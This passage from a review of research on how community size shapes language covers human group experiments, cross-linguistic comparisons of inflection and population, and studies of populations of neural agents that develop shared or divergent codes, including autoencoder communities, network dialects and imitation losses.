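Structure grew in both kinds of group, but faster in the groups of eight, and their final languages scored 0.11 higher on average (standard error 0.04, p = 0.006). For example, one member of a large group typed "wowo-ik" for a shape moving up and to the right, where "wowo" named the shape, "i" meant up and "k" meant right. Members of the larger groups had to agree with more people and had less time with each partner, yet by the end their labels were about as similar to each other as those in the small groups (a difference of −0.03, standard error 0.05). The large and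 small groups also did not clearly differ in how often the guesser was right (p = 0.083).

The groups of eight all reached similar scores for structure. The groups of four varied much more. Some built systematic languages, while others relied on arbitrary labels to the end, which explains part of the difference in average scores between the two group sizes.

Raviv and colleagues expected larger groups to need more structure because their members encounter more versions of each label and share less history with each partner. Each factor predicted a bigger gain in structure from one round to the next, but when the researchers put both into one model, only the variety of labels remained significant. This is weaker evidence than the effect of group size, because the researchers set group size but only observed variety. Variety also fell as the game went on, while structure grew more slowly in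 later rounds. The model has no term for the round, so some of the link between variety and structure may reflect the passage of time.

An earlier experiment also casts doubt on variety as the cause. In *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages*, Atkinson, Kirby and Smith (2015) had individuals learn a language from either one speaker or several, and found that the number of speakers had no effect. If variety matters, it may do so only when people also have to make themselves understood.

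### Comparing the world's languages

*Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure* (Lupyan and Dale, 2010) provides the best-known evidence from real languages. Lupyan and Dale combined population figures for 2,236 languages with 28 features from a grammatical database. The features concern inflection, the changes to a word's form that carry grammatical information. For example, an English speaker uses a separate verb to say "I finished drinking the tea", whereas a Russian speaker adds a prefix to "drank". Speakers of Yagua, a language of Peru, choose among five verb endings depending on how long ago something happened.

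The demographic figures, above all the number of native speakers, predicted 26 of the 28 features, and 23 of these results remained after Lupyan and Dale controlled for language family. Languages with more speakers generally relied more on separate words and less on inflection. Lupyan and Dale suggest this is because widely spoken languages attract adult learners, who struggle with complicated endings and fail to pass them on. They call this the linguistic niche hypothesis. Raviv and colleagues tested a different explanation, since nobody joined their groups late.

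Later studies disagree about the role of adult learners. *Language Structures May Adapt to the Sociolinguistic Environment* (2018) points out that Lupyan and Dale used the number of native speakers as a stand-in for the amount of adult learning. *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* (Koplenig, 2019) separated the two and found that the number of speakers was related to structure but the proportion of non-native speakers seemingly was not. Koplenig maintains the second finding in *Still No Evidence for an Effect of the Proportion of Non-Native Speakers* (2024), a reply to critics.

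A more basic difficulty is that languages are not independent of each other. Spanish and Portuguese have similar grammars because both descend from Latin, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence. Lupyan and Dale allowed for this by grouping languages into families, but that ignores how closely the members of a family are related. In *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023) instead used a family tree of the world's languages and the distances between the places where people speak them. Their sample of 1,291 languages came from a newer and more complete database. They scored each language on "fusion", how far its grammatical markers attach to other words, and "informativity", how many distinctions its grammar makes obligatory.

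The niche hypothesis predicts lower fusion and informativity scores for languages with many speakers, many adult learners or many neighbouring languages. Shcherbakova and colleagues found no such relationship, and the few associations they found were weakly or moderately positive. Ancestry accounted for 92% of the variation in fusion and 68% of the variation in informativity. In southern Africa, Southern Sotho has more than 5 million native speakers and 7 million other speakers, but scores 1.38 standard deviations above the world average for fusion. East Taa has 2,500 speakers and scores 1.43 standard deviations below the average.

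Shcherbakova and colleagues also reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's published complexity scores. With the new controls, the relationship between complexity and population was still negative but tiny (−0.02). Lupyan and Dale had included languages with data on as few as three of the 28 features. When the reanalysis included only languages with data on at least 35% of the features, the relationship disappeared. Shcherbakova and colleagues suspect that gaps in the older data produced much of the original result.

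This has not ended the argument. Lupyan and Raviv (2024) responded to the conflicting literature with *A cautionary note on sociodemographic predictors of linguistic complexity*, whose subtitle attributes different conclusions to different measures and analyses. In *Macroevolutionary analysis of polysynthesis*, Bromham and colleagues (2025) also accounted for ancestry but examined a single trait, polysynthesis, which lets speakers express in one word what would take a whole sentence in English. They found that polysynthetic languages are more likely to be small and isolated, and that contact with other languages tends to erode the trait. Isolation can be linked to one kind of complexity even if a broad index of inflection shows no such link.

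A language can have complex word forms and still be regular. *Linguistic correlates of societal variation* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the languages of large, open societies as seemingly simpler in their word forms and more compositional, but more complex in their sentence structure. Turkish has many endings, which would raise its fusion score, but most of them are very regular and each has a clear meaning. The laboratory measure would give a language like that a high score for structure. "Wowo-ik", for example, is equally systematic whether it is read as two words or as one word with endings. The null result of Shcherbakova and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against the claim that large societies lose inflection, but much weaker evidence about compositionality. They suggest measuring how far each language departs from having one form for each meaning.

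Comparisons across languages cover real communities over centuries. But languages with many speakers also tend to have more contact with outsiders, more adult learners and looser social networks, and researchers can control only for what someone has recorded. Shcherbakova and colleagues had figures on the proportion of non-native speakers for only 120 of their languages. An experimenter can change the size of a group and keep the rest the same, so the study by Raviv and colleagues is better evidence that size itself can affect structure. It cannot show that size did so in the history of any language. Raviv and colleagues expect their result to scale up because real communities have more to talk about and more time to do it, but their largest group was eight adults who all met each other. The effect could be real but too weak to detect beside what languages inherit from their ancestors.

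### Memory, roles and familiar partners

Experimenters who train populations of networks also set the group size directly, so the laboratory study is the closer comparison. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, observed that larger neural populations did not develop more compositional codes when agents exchanged discrete symbols. They proposed that the networks lacked two things that shape human language, limited memory and alternating speaker and listener roles.

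A member of a group of eight who tried to remember every partner's own label for every scene would need up to 161 labels, compared with 69 in a group of four. A rule is much easier to remember. Networks, however, usually have enough capacity to memorise every speaker's code.

Galke and colleagues suggest giving agents too little capacity to store a separate message for every object from every speaker. But Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, note that cutting a network's capacity to the theoretical minimum is not feasible, because networks learn well partly because they have surplus capacity. Limiting a listener's training time, as in the single-pair experiments that restarted the listener after every update, may be a more practical way to make memorising difficult.

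Like people, networks seem to do better with regular languages. Galke and Raviv describe an earlier study that taught the same artificial languages to people, small networks and the language model GPT-3. All three generalised better when the language had more structure. The difference between people and networks may therefore depend less on which languages networks learn easily than on whether the game rewards a speaker for being easy to learn from.

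The other proposed difference is that people both speak and listen. They can say anything they can understand, and participants in the laboratory study alternated between describing and guessing. Only one of the 13 papers on neural agents that Galke and colleagues list has agents that do both. By 2024, Galke and Raviv considered the mismatch with people at least partly resolved, because larger populations of agents did develop more systematic codes when agents learned at different speeds or when each speaker formed a unit with its own listener.

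Galke and Raviv add that people keep track of what their partners know and adjust their language accordingly, which agents in these populations generally cannot do. A speaker that is not told which listener it is paired with cannot form a conceptual pact with one listener and use plainer language with the rest. Such agents therefore lack the private shortcuts that small human groups are thought to rely on, which removes part of the reason to expect small and large groups to differ.

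The amount of practice also differs greatly. Each person in the laboratory study took part in about 320 turns, while a pair of networks in Fitzgerald's experiment played together for more than a million steps before changing partners. Agents that have spent that long together are hardly strangers in Wray and Grace's sense, even in a large group.

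## The first tests: communities of encoders and decoders

In *Shaping representation through communication* (2019), Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues carried out one of the first searches for a community-size effect in neural networks. They started from the same linguistic theories, including those of Wray and Grace and of Lupyan and Dale, and asked whether the effect is unique to people. Their agents sent each other lists of numbers instead of symbols. This makes the agents easier to train, but it also makes it easy for them to communicate without a common code.

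### Autoencoders in changing pairs

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to compress data. The encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers, z = e(x), and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list, x′ = d(z). Training reduces the reconstruction error, the distance between the pixels of x and those of x′. Researchers are often more interested in z than in the rebuilt image, because a good summary of an image is useful for other tasks. Tieleman and colleagues treat the encoder as a speaker, the decoder as a listener and z as the message, which makes an ordinary autoencoder a single fixed pair playing a reconstruction game.

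A community of size K has K encoders and K decoders, which the program pairs at random at every step. Tieleman and colleagues expected this to push each encoder towards codes that every decoder could use. These codes would lack conventions specific to any one pair and would describe the images more abstractly.

An encoder gets much better feedback than a speaker that sends symbols. The numbers in its code can change by small amounts, so training can pass the decoder's error back through the code and compute whether a higher or lower value for each number would have helped.

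The researchers trained communities of size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories, they used larger networks and communities of no more than 8.

### Worse copies and slightly better categories

Larger communities rebuilt the images less accurately. Tieleman and colleagues ask whether their codes keep less pixel-level detail and more information about what the image shows. Larger communities may also do worse because each member trains less often, and Tieleman and colleagues do not state whether these communities trained for longer. However, they plot their other measures against reconstruction error at different points in training, so readers can compare communities at the same level of error.

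Tieleman and colleagues first tested how well a linear classifier, trained on the codes from each frozen encoder, could identify the digit or object. A linear classifier can only add up the numbers in the code with different weights, so it succeeds only if the code already separates the classes in a simple way. On MNIST, accuracy rose fairly steadily with community size. On CIFAR-100, communities did better than single autoencoders, but accuracy stopped improving beyond two to four members. The researchers describe the gains as small in absolute terms.

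They also compared the CIFAR-100 codes with human feature norms, which are lists of the attributes people give for familiar things, such as having whiskers or a seat. For the 68 categories in both collections, they averaged the codes of each category's images and measured how similar every pair of categories was, once by the codes and once by the human attributes. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities rose with community size. This is close to the calculation behind topographic similarity, but it does not show that the codes are compositional, because the code for tigers can be closer to the code for wolves than to the code for chairs without any part of it standing for whiskers.

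A community of 32 has 32 times as many weights as one autoencoder, and 32 random starts, one of which may be lucky. As a control, Tieleman and colleagues trained 32 isolated autoencoders on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-100. Each encoder kept its own decoder throughout, so the group had the same total capacity as the largest community but no exchange of partners. The researchers compared the communities with both the average and the best of these autoencoders, and concluded that the gain came from training in a community. (Chaabouni and colleagues later made a similar comparison with the best single pair.)

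Results also varied less between runs in larger communities. Tieleman and colleagues attribute this to the members' need to agree on a shared representation. A simpler explanation is that each score is averaged over the members, and an average over more members varies less anyway.

A later experiment did not find the same benefit. In *Socially Supervised Representation Learning*, Taylor, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2021) trained populations of three autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. In one version, each agent rebuilt its own image from another agent's code. When both agents saw the same image, a setup equivalent to the method of Tieleman and colleagues, the codes were no better for classification than those of a plain autoencoder. On MNIST, the method helped only when the agents saw different images of the same digit. The best setting they tried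 then reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the plain autoencoder.

This is probably because a decoder cannot copy one handwritten 7 exactly from a description of another. It does best when the code describes what all 7s have in common, so the gain comes from a change in the task. Taylor and colleagues say that their results seem to contradict the earlier finding. They used only three agents, and the gains that Tieleman and colleagues found on MNIST grew with community size, so the conflict is not decisive. But it is a reason to be cautious about an effect that was already small.

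### Identifying the encoder from its code

A decoder can learn several encoders' private codes if it can tell which encoder produced the code it receives, and the encoder can include that information in the code. Suppose one number in the code measures how far a digit slants. Encoder A uses 0.8 for a strong slant to the right, and encoder B uses −0.8. A decoder that saw only this number could not tell which way the digit slants. But if A always sets another number to 0 and B always sets it to 1, the decoder can learn to flip the sign of the slant number whenever the other number is 1.

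Tieleman and colleagues compare this to an encoder "signing" its codes. The signature lets decoders identify the encoder even though the procedure keeps encoders anonymous. Nobody designed it to happen, but training by gradient descent reinforces whatever lowers the error. In the earlier example with four coloured shapes, the speaker that used only new letters in effect signed its messages too.

To test for signing, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the encoder from the code alone. Its accuracy was:

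| Community size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Part of the fall in the classifier's accuracy on MNIST occurs because guessing gets harder with more encoders. If the classifier recognised some codes with certainty and guessed the rest, it would have recognised 68% of the codes with two encoders, 16% with four, 7% with eight and 3% with sixteen. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, and in the largest of these communities the codes contained little that a linear classifier could use to identify the encoder. On CIFAR-100, the encoders remained perfectly identifiable at every size. Tieleman and colleagues suggest that co-adaptation is harder to overcome with more diverse images, but the CIFAR-100 networks also had a different and larger architecture,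 which may have made it easier for encoders to leave identifiable traces in their codes.

Two encoders could differ in one number and agree on all the others, so a perfect score does not prove that they use unrelated codes. A score near chance does not prove that they share a code either, since they might differ in ways that a linear classifier cannot detect. Still, the CIFAR-100 result shows that random pairing did not make the encoders interchangeable, and the decoders had all the information they needed to treat each encoder differently.

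The researchers tried to prevent this with a penalty. Let pₑ(z) be the probability that the classifier gives to encoder e after seeing code z. They added this term to the reconstruction error:

penalty = Σ pₑ(z) · log pₑ(z), summed over all encoders e.

The penalty is the negative of the classifier's entropy, or uncertainty. With two encoders, it is 0 when the classifier assigns all probability to one encoder and −0.69 when it assigns the two equal probability. Training lowers the total loss, so it favours codes that make the classifier's output uncertain. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the penalty acts on the encoder. The idea comes from domain adaptation, where researchers train a network to discard information about which dataset an example came from.

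It is unclear how well the penalty worked, because Tieleman and colleagues do not report the identification test again after adding it. An encoder could also satisfy the penalty by changing its signature to one that this particular classifier does not detect. If the communities in the main results trained with the penalty, as the description of the method suggests, the control does not isolate the effect of changing partners, because the isolated autoencoders had no penalty. Some of the communities' advantage could then come from the penalty itself.

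### A population that sends symbols

Fitzgerald tested the same general idea in 2019 with discrete messages of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The speaker saw a computer-generated picture of a coloured shape, and the listener had to pick it out from four candidates. Both networks learned with REINFORCE. The populations had two, six or ten networks, counting both speakers and listeners.

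Fitzgerald trained each network in four long blocks, with one partner per block, regardless of population size, so networks in larger populations got no less practice. In a population of two, each network had the same partner in all four blocks.

Fitzgerald tested a speaker and a listener taken from two separately trained populations of the same size. The parts of each network that process images stayed frozen, while the parts that produce and interpret messages restarted from random weights. The new pair learned to communicate about 1,000 unseen pictures, with five candidates instead of four. Pairs from populations learned faster and became more accurate than pairs whose image networks came from single-pair training.

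This reset erases the old languages, so the test measures generalisation in the image networks, not in the code. It resembles the classifier test of Tieleman and colleagues, since both measure whether varied partners help a network extract more useful information from a picture. Varied partners helped in both tests, but Fitzgerald found no steady improvement with population size, since populations of six did better than populations of ten.

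Populations of six and ten also differ less than they seem to. In a population of six, a speaker has only three possible listeners, so at least one of its four blocks repeats a partner. In a population of ten, a speaker can train with at most four of the five listeners. The larger population therefore adds at most one or two partners per network and leaves some pairs that never train together. Fitzgerald suggests that these sparser connections may affect whether a language converges. The published curves average only four test pairs for each size, so chance may also explain part of the difference between six and ten.

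### From numbers to symbols

Continuous codes have plenty of room for a signature. The CIFAR-100 encoders output 256 numbers, and one of them would be enough to distinguish all the members. Symbols can also carry signatures. In a game with portraits, Toquebiau and colleagues compared ten agents who both speak and listen with a population of five speakers and five listeners in fixed roles. They trained both groups until 95% of exchanges succeeded. Two agents from the first group used the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time, compared with 16% for two fixed speakers. The fixed speakers relied on different parts of a 100-symbol vocabulary, and the listeners learned each speaker's habits.

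Agents with continuous messages can converge on one code. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) built a population from seven image-recognition networks of different kinds. They froze these networks and trained only small added layers that send and interpret messages, which are lists of numbers. Different senders ended up with very similar messages for the same image.

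Mahaut and colleagues also ran, in effect, the reverse of the identification test. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 52 new kinds of object from one sender's messages, then applied it unchanged to the other senders' messages. Its average accuracy on these was between 83% and 90%, about as good as on the messages it had learned from. These senders probably converged more easily than the encoders of Tieleman and colleagues because each had only one small layer to train, on top of a network that already recognised objects, whereas the encoders learned everything from scratch. When Mahaut and colleagues switched to symbols, they informally observed that the senders used separate codes and the receivers learned all of them.

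Changing partners alone does not force speakers to agree, whether they send numbers or symbols. Michel and colleagues later proved this formally.

Other findings about continuous codes are harder to carry over to symbols. A linear classifier can show that a list of numbers separates cats from chairs, but not whether a string of symbols would have reusable parts. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, by Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), compared the two kinds of message, using symbols and drawn sketches, in a quantity game played by a single pair of agents. Both worked well for the quantities seen in training, but neither produced a compositional code. For unseen quantities, the agents usually reused the symbol for the highest number they knew, or drew the same sketch for all of them.

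Symbols may also limit a code in ways that numbers do not. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) concludes that agents with a discrete channel tend to develop the simplest code that lets them communicate accurately. If so, the channel already removes some of the unnecessary detail that a community of encoders is supposed to remove, so adding partners may help less.

Finally, agents are harder to train when they communicate in symbols, so a poor result in a population that uses symbols may have little to do with the population. With 64 candidate images, the population of Mahaut and colleagues averaged 98.2% accuracy when it sent 64 numbers. When it sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 256, it reached 62.4% if training used a smooth approximation to the choice of symbol, and 5.6% with REINFORCE.

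## Whether a community settles on one shared language

In the experiments described so far, changing partners did not reliably lead speakers to use the same code, but most of those speakers never listened. An agent that both speaks and listens may be more likely to speak as others do, because what it learns by listening can also guide what it says. Several experiments have tested whether communities of such agents settle on one language.

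The answer depends on whether "one language" means that the agents understand each other or that they use the same messages for the same things. A Swede and a Norwegian can often hold a conversation in which each speaks their own language, and neural agents that have learned each other's codes can do the same. A success rate therefore measures only understanding. Researchers have to compare the agents' messages to find out whether they match.

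### Why three agents differ from two

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, showed two agents different halves of a picture that contained one small coloured shape. Both agents had to choose the right caption for the whole picture, such as "there is a blue square", from ten candidates. In more than 80% of the pictures, only one agent could see the shape. Each agent made a guess, sent the other an eight-bit message, and guessed again. The agents succeeded only if both final guesses were right.

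After training, each agent played with a copy of itself. An agent that speaks the code it understands should do as well with its copy as with its partner. Two agents that had trained only with each other did well together, but each succeeded only about 10% of the time with its copy, which is no better than chance. In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, where everyone played with everyone, agents did as well with their copies as with others.

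If there are only two agents, A and B, each hears only the other. A can therefore speak code X and understand code Y, while B speaks Y and understands X. They always understand each other, but neither would understand its own messages. If a third agent, C, has to understand both A and B and can interpret each message in only one way, A and B cannot give the same message different meanings. The simplest solution is for all three to speak and understand one code.

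The agents could also have succeeded without a shared code, because C could learn two codes that use different messages. Eight bits allow 256 messages, enough for four separate codes for the 56 combinations of colour and shape in the game. Each of the three agents could therefore have used a different code, understanding the other two but not its own. Their success with copies of themselves suggests that they did not, probably because one code is easier to learn than two. But Graesser and colleagues did not compare the agents' messages directly, so the agents may still have used different messages for some pictures.

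In groups of more than three agents, group size made little difference to learning speed. Each agent needed about 150,000 to 200,000 plays before the average success rate reached 75%. By contrast, larger groups take longer to agree in the naming game, an older and simpler model.

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found the same jump between two and three agents in a foraging game, and they did compare the messages. Two agents move around a small grid that contains two items. Each agent can see the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring one at the same moment. At every step, each agent sends the other one of four symbols. Some agents also trained with copies of themselves, a method known as self-play:

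| Training group | Success with others | Success with own copy | Language similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.215 |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.527 |
| Two agents, with self-play | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.598 |

Without self-play, the two agents' messages were no more alike than random strings drawn from four symbols, which would match in about a quarter of their positions. Adding a third agent made the messages much more alike, but they were still far from identical, even though the agents almost always succeeded together. In larger groups, similarity rose a little further and then levelled off.

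Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also offer a proof that in any group of three or more successful agents, the languages must be similar to some degree. For an agent C that plays well with A, they define a threshold as the lowest similarity to A's language that a partner's language can have if the partner is to play well with C. Since B plays well with C, B's language must be at least that similar to A's. This bound is true by definition and means little unless the threshold is high. If C can learn two unrelated codes, the threshold may be close to zero, and A and B can speak completely different languages.

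### Larger groups that speak less alike

Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*, found that agents' messages became less alike as their groups grew. Half the agents see only colours and half see only shapes, and every exchange pairs one of each. The two agents are given a row of ten objects and an instruction such as "find the blue circle". A speaker that sees only colours can locate the blue objects but can't tell which of them is a circle. It sends a message of ten bits, or ten ordinary numbers in another version, and the listener, which sees only shapes, picks an object. In other exchanges the roles are reversed.

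Agents found the right object 23.6% of the time without messages and 97.2% of the time with them. The second figure was the maximum possible because some rows contained more than one object that fitted the description.

Kim and Oh increased the number of agents in each camp into the hundreds and compared the messages that members of the same camp sent about the same row. They used cosine similarity, which treats messages as arrows and is 1 when two arrows point the same way. As the camps grew, similarity fell in both camps and for both kinds of message, but the success rate didn't change. Too little training probably doesn't explain the fall, because each group trained until its results on separate validation data stopped improving, and larger groups had more time to improve.

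Similarity also fell when both agents could see whole objects and only the speaker knew the target, and when photographs replaced the coloured shapes. The split between seeing colours and seeing shapes is therefore not the only cause of the drop.

Kim and Oh also mapped the messages, but their maps are weak evidence that speakers in large groups agree more, especially since the direct comparison shows the opposite. The maps place similar messages close together. In small groups, the messages clustered by speaker, and in large groups they clustered by content. However, such maps show which messages are neighbours much more reliably than how far apart they are.

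The split into two camps may explain why these agents behaved differently from those of Graesser and colleagues. Every agent both speaks and listens, but agents that see only colours hear only from agents that see only shapes, so they never learn how others describe colours. In this respect, the game is closer to one with fixed speakers and listeners, where each speaker can keep its own code as long as the listeners learn it. The listeners also already know part of the answer. A listener that can see two circles only needs to find out which one is blue, so it may succeed without fully understanding the speaker's code.

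### Links and dialects

In all three group-size experiments, every agent could meet every possible partner. In a real community, people talk mostly to those around them, and researchers have reproduced this by restricting which agents can play together.

Graesser and colleagues trained two communities of ten agents separately, then let some agents play with members of the other community. When the researchers created each possible link between the communities with a probability of 0.1, members of different communities succeeded together 42.1% of the time after 200,000 plays. The rate rose to 51.1% with a probability of 0.15 and 65.6% with 0.2, but hardly changed above that, reaching 66.7% with 0.5 and 66.3% with 0.75. How often the agents used the links also mattered. These runs had twice as much play between the communities as within them. When there was half as much play between them as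 within them, agents that had never met succeeded together only 52.4% of the time, compared with 65.6%.

Contact between two communities could also replace one of their languages. When one community was clearly larger, both ended up with a code that the larger community's original agents understood almost perfectly and the smaller community's original agents barely understood. Communities of similar size developed a mixture of their two codes, and their messages varied less than before. When five communities formed a chain, neighbouring communities understood each other well, but those at opposite ends did little better than chance.

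Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, studied single groups of ten agents. A speaker sends one of four signals, and then the speaker and listener each choose one of four actions. They earn a reward if their actions match, and a penalty discourages them from choosing the same action every time. The researchers compared four kinds of network:

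- In a fully connected network, everyone can play with everyone.
- In a ring, each agent plays only with its two neighbours.
- A "small-world" network is a ring with a few extra links between distant agents.
- In a random network, each possible link has the same chance of existing.

The fully connected and random networks developed almost uniform codes. The ring and small-world networks developed local dialects, and the same agent often used one vocabulary when speaking and another when listening. The number of links does not explain the difference, since agents in the random network averaged about two partners each, the same as in the ring. Distance between agents seems to matter more. When Dubova and colleagues added more long-distance links to the ring, the codes became more alike, both across agents and between each agent's speaking and listening.

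A ring of ten allows the same arrangement as a pair, in which every second agent speaks X and understands Y, and the rest speak Y and understand X. Each agent then understands both neighbours but not its own messages. Dubova and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for agents with two vocabularies. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a ring of fifteen, where an agent's messages could resemble a non-neighbour's more than its direct partner's.

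The agents in the ring earned the highest average reward, even though they had no common language. Dubova and colleagues think these agents had learned to avoid the penalty by varying their actions but not to coordinate through signals. Agents in the fully connected and random networks varied their actions less, which made their actions more likely to match even without useful signals. This may account for some of their apparent agreement.

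Dialects also appeared in the two-camp game. Kim and Oh arranged 64 agents from each camp in a line and let each talk only to members of the other camp within a certain distance. When agents could reach only their closest partners, many small clusters of similar messages formed, with little relation to the agents' positions. With a reach of 16 places, broader dialects formed that corresponded to position along the line. As the reach grew, messages from distant agents became more alike, and agents that had never trained together understood each other better.

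Kim and Oh then looked for a network with few links in which as many agents as possible could understand each other. With 16 agents in each camp, they allowed each agent to send messages to only three partners instead of 16, which removes 81.25% of the links. A search program tried many networks and favoured those with higher success rates. The results were:

| Network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All links | 95.0% |
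| Best network found | 89.4% |
| Random links | 57.8% |
| Links to neighbours | 45.4% |
| All links to the same three agents in each camp | 38.4% |

The best network lost 5.6 percentage points, or 5.89% of the original success rate. One agent in each camp was a hub that received messages from more than 12 of the 16 agents in the other camp. A hub gives many speakers the same listener, which may make their languages less likely to diverge. But sending every message to the same three agents gave the worst result, presumably because the other thirteen in each camp never practised listening. Kim and Oh report only success rates for these networks, so it is unclear whether hubs make messages more alike or only easier to understand.

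### Imitating the speaker

Toquebiau and colleagues make agreement part of what each agent learns. A speaker sends a single symbol to identify a target item in a scene that both agents can see, and the listener guesses the target. Each agent has one network for items and one for symbols, which together score how well each symbol fits each item. It uses both networks whether speaking or listening. A listener chooses the item that best fits the symbol it received, while a speaker favours symbols that fit the target well and the other items badly.

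Training uses three losses:

- speaking loss = −R · log π(w)
- understanding loss = −log p(target)
- imitation loss = −log π′(w)

Here, w is the symbol the speaker sent, and π(w) is the probability the speaker assigned to sending it. R is 1 if the listener guessed correctly and 0 otherwise. The listener assigned probability p(target) to the target, and π′(w) is the probability that it would have sent w if it had been the speaker. The listener's total loss is the understanding loss plus β times the imitation loss, where β sets the weight of imitation and is 0.2 in the main experiments.

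Suppose the listener gives the target a probability of 0.5 and would have sent the speaker's symbol with a probability of 0.1. Its understanding loss is 0.69 and its imitation loss is 2.30, so with β at 0.2 the total is 1.15. The update makes the listener more likely to interpret the symbol correctly and to use it for a similar target. The speaker learns only from success, because its loss after a failure is zero. In that case only the listener adjusts, after finding out the right answer.

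No gradients pass between agents, and no central program assigns their symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues tested a different kind of imitation, in which speakers copy the best speaker in the population.

Conventionality is the probability that two agents choose the same symbol for the same target and scene. To measure it, the researchers show the scene to all N agents. If u agents choose a particular symbol, that symbol contributes u(u − 1) / N(N − 1), and the score for the scene is the sum of these contributions. For example, if seven of ten agents choose one symbol and the other three choose another, the score is (42 + 6) / 90, or about 53%.

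Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten agents for two million exchanges on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, with ten portraits in each scene. They compared agents that played both roles with populations of five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners:

| Weight of imitation (β) | Success, both roles | Conventionality, both roles | Success, fixed roles | Conventionality, fixed roles |
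|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 76.6% | 33.8% |

Imitation makes agents more alike but less successful. This may be because the imitation loss does not depend on the reward, so a listener copies symbols that failed as well as symbols that worked. A little imitation gives a better trade-off than a lot. For agents in both roles, raising β from 0 to 0.2 increased conventionality by 14.3 points and lowered success by 1.2 points, while raising it from 0.2 to 1 increased conventionality by only 4.6 points and lowered success by 8.2.

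Playing both roles made a larger difference than imitation. Even without imitation, agents that played both roles had a conventionality of 68.4%, compared with 13.8% for fixed speakers. Because each agent uses the same networks for both roles, learning to understand a symbol also changes how likely the agent is to use it. Toquebiau and colleagues did not test agents that alternate roles but use separate networks for each, so the results don't separate the effect of alternating roles from the effect of sharing networks.

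The fixed speakers still had separate vocabularies in the runs that continued to 95% success, so slower learning alone does not explain their low conventionality. They needed 20 million exchanges to reach that level, compared with about 500,000 for agents that played both roles and imitated.

The gap was even wider on ManyNames, a collection of everyday photographs in which the agents had to distinguish only two objects. Fixed speakers and listeners succeeded 97.9% of the time, but two speakers chose the same symbol in only 1.6% of cases. Agents that played both roles, with β at 0.2, succeeded 99.6% of the time and had a conventionality of 94.1%.

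### Communities of 100 and 1,000

Toquebiau and colleagues also trained much larger groups on ManyNames. Each agent took part in an average of 100,000 exchanges, regardless of group size:

| Number of agents | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Unlike the agents of Kim and Oh, these agents agreed as much in large groups as in small ones. Success was slightly lower in the larger groups, where a useful symbol takes longer to reach everyone. Judging by the learning curves, the researchers think groups of all three sizes would eventually reach about the same level of success.

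In another experiment with 100 agents, the researchers tested whether a more conventional language is easier for a newcomer to learn. They trained populations to describe colours, with different amounts of imitation, stopped each at 95% success, and then added a new agent that only listened. The newcomer needed about 10,000 exchanges on average to reach the same level in populations trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in those trained with β at 1. All the newcomers learned with the same settings, so the difference came from the languages.

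This differs from Li and Bowling's test, in which a new listener learns from one frozen speaker. A newcomer to a community has to understand everyone, so it has less to learn when they all use the same symbols. More conventional populations also use fewer symbols. With portraits, about 77 symbols made up 95% of messages without imitation, compared with about 36 when β was 0.2. Faster learning therefore does not require a more regular code, and a code of single symbols has no parts to combine in a regular way.

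The researchers also used 100 agents to study how often agents should learn and change partners. On the portraits, success and conventionality were lower when agents updated after a batch of 10 scenes instead of after every scene, and fell further with batches of 100 and 500. Success also fell when agents updated after every scene but kept the same partner for longer, so frequent learning and frequent changes of partner both seem to help. This could partly explain why agreement was lower in the two-camp game, where agents learned from batches of 256.

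### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Who plays with whom | Message | How speakers learn | Agreement in larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graesser and colleagues | Everyone, in the tests of group size | 8 bits | From rewards | Agents understand themselves from three agents on, with no direct comparison of messages |
| Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues | Everyone, in the tests of group size | One of 4 symbols per step | From rewards | Rises, then levels off |
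| Kim and Oh | Only members of opposite camps | 10 bits or 10 numbers | From the listener's gradients | Falls |
| Toquebiau and colleagues | Everyone | One of 100 symbols | From rewards, and by imitation when listening | Stays about the same |

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Kim and Oh's because their own agents send messages in both directions during a game and train without central control. One-way messages cannot be the whole explanation, because only one agent speaks in each exchange in the game of Toquebiau and colleagues, and their agents still agree in groups of 1,000.

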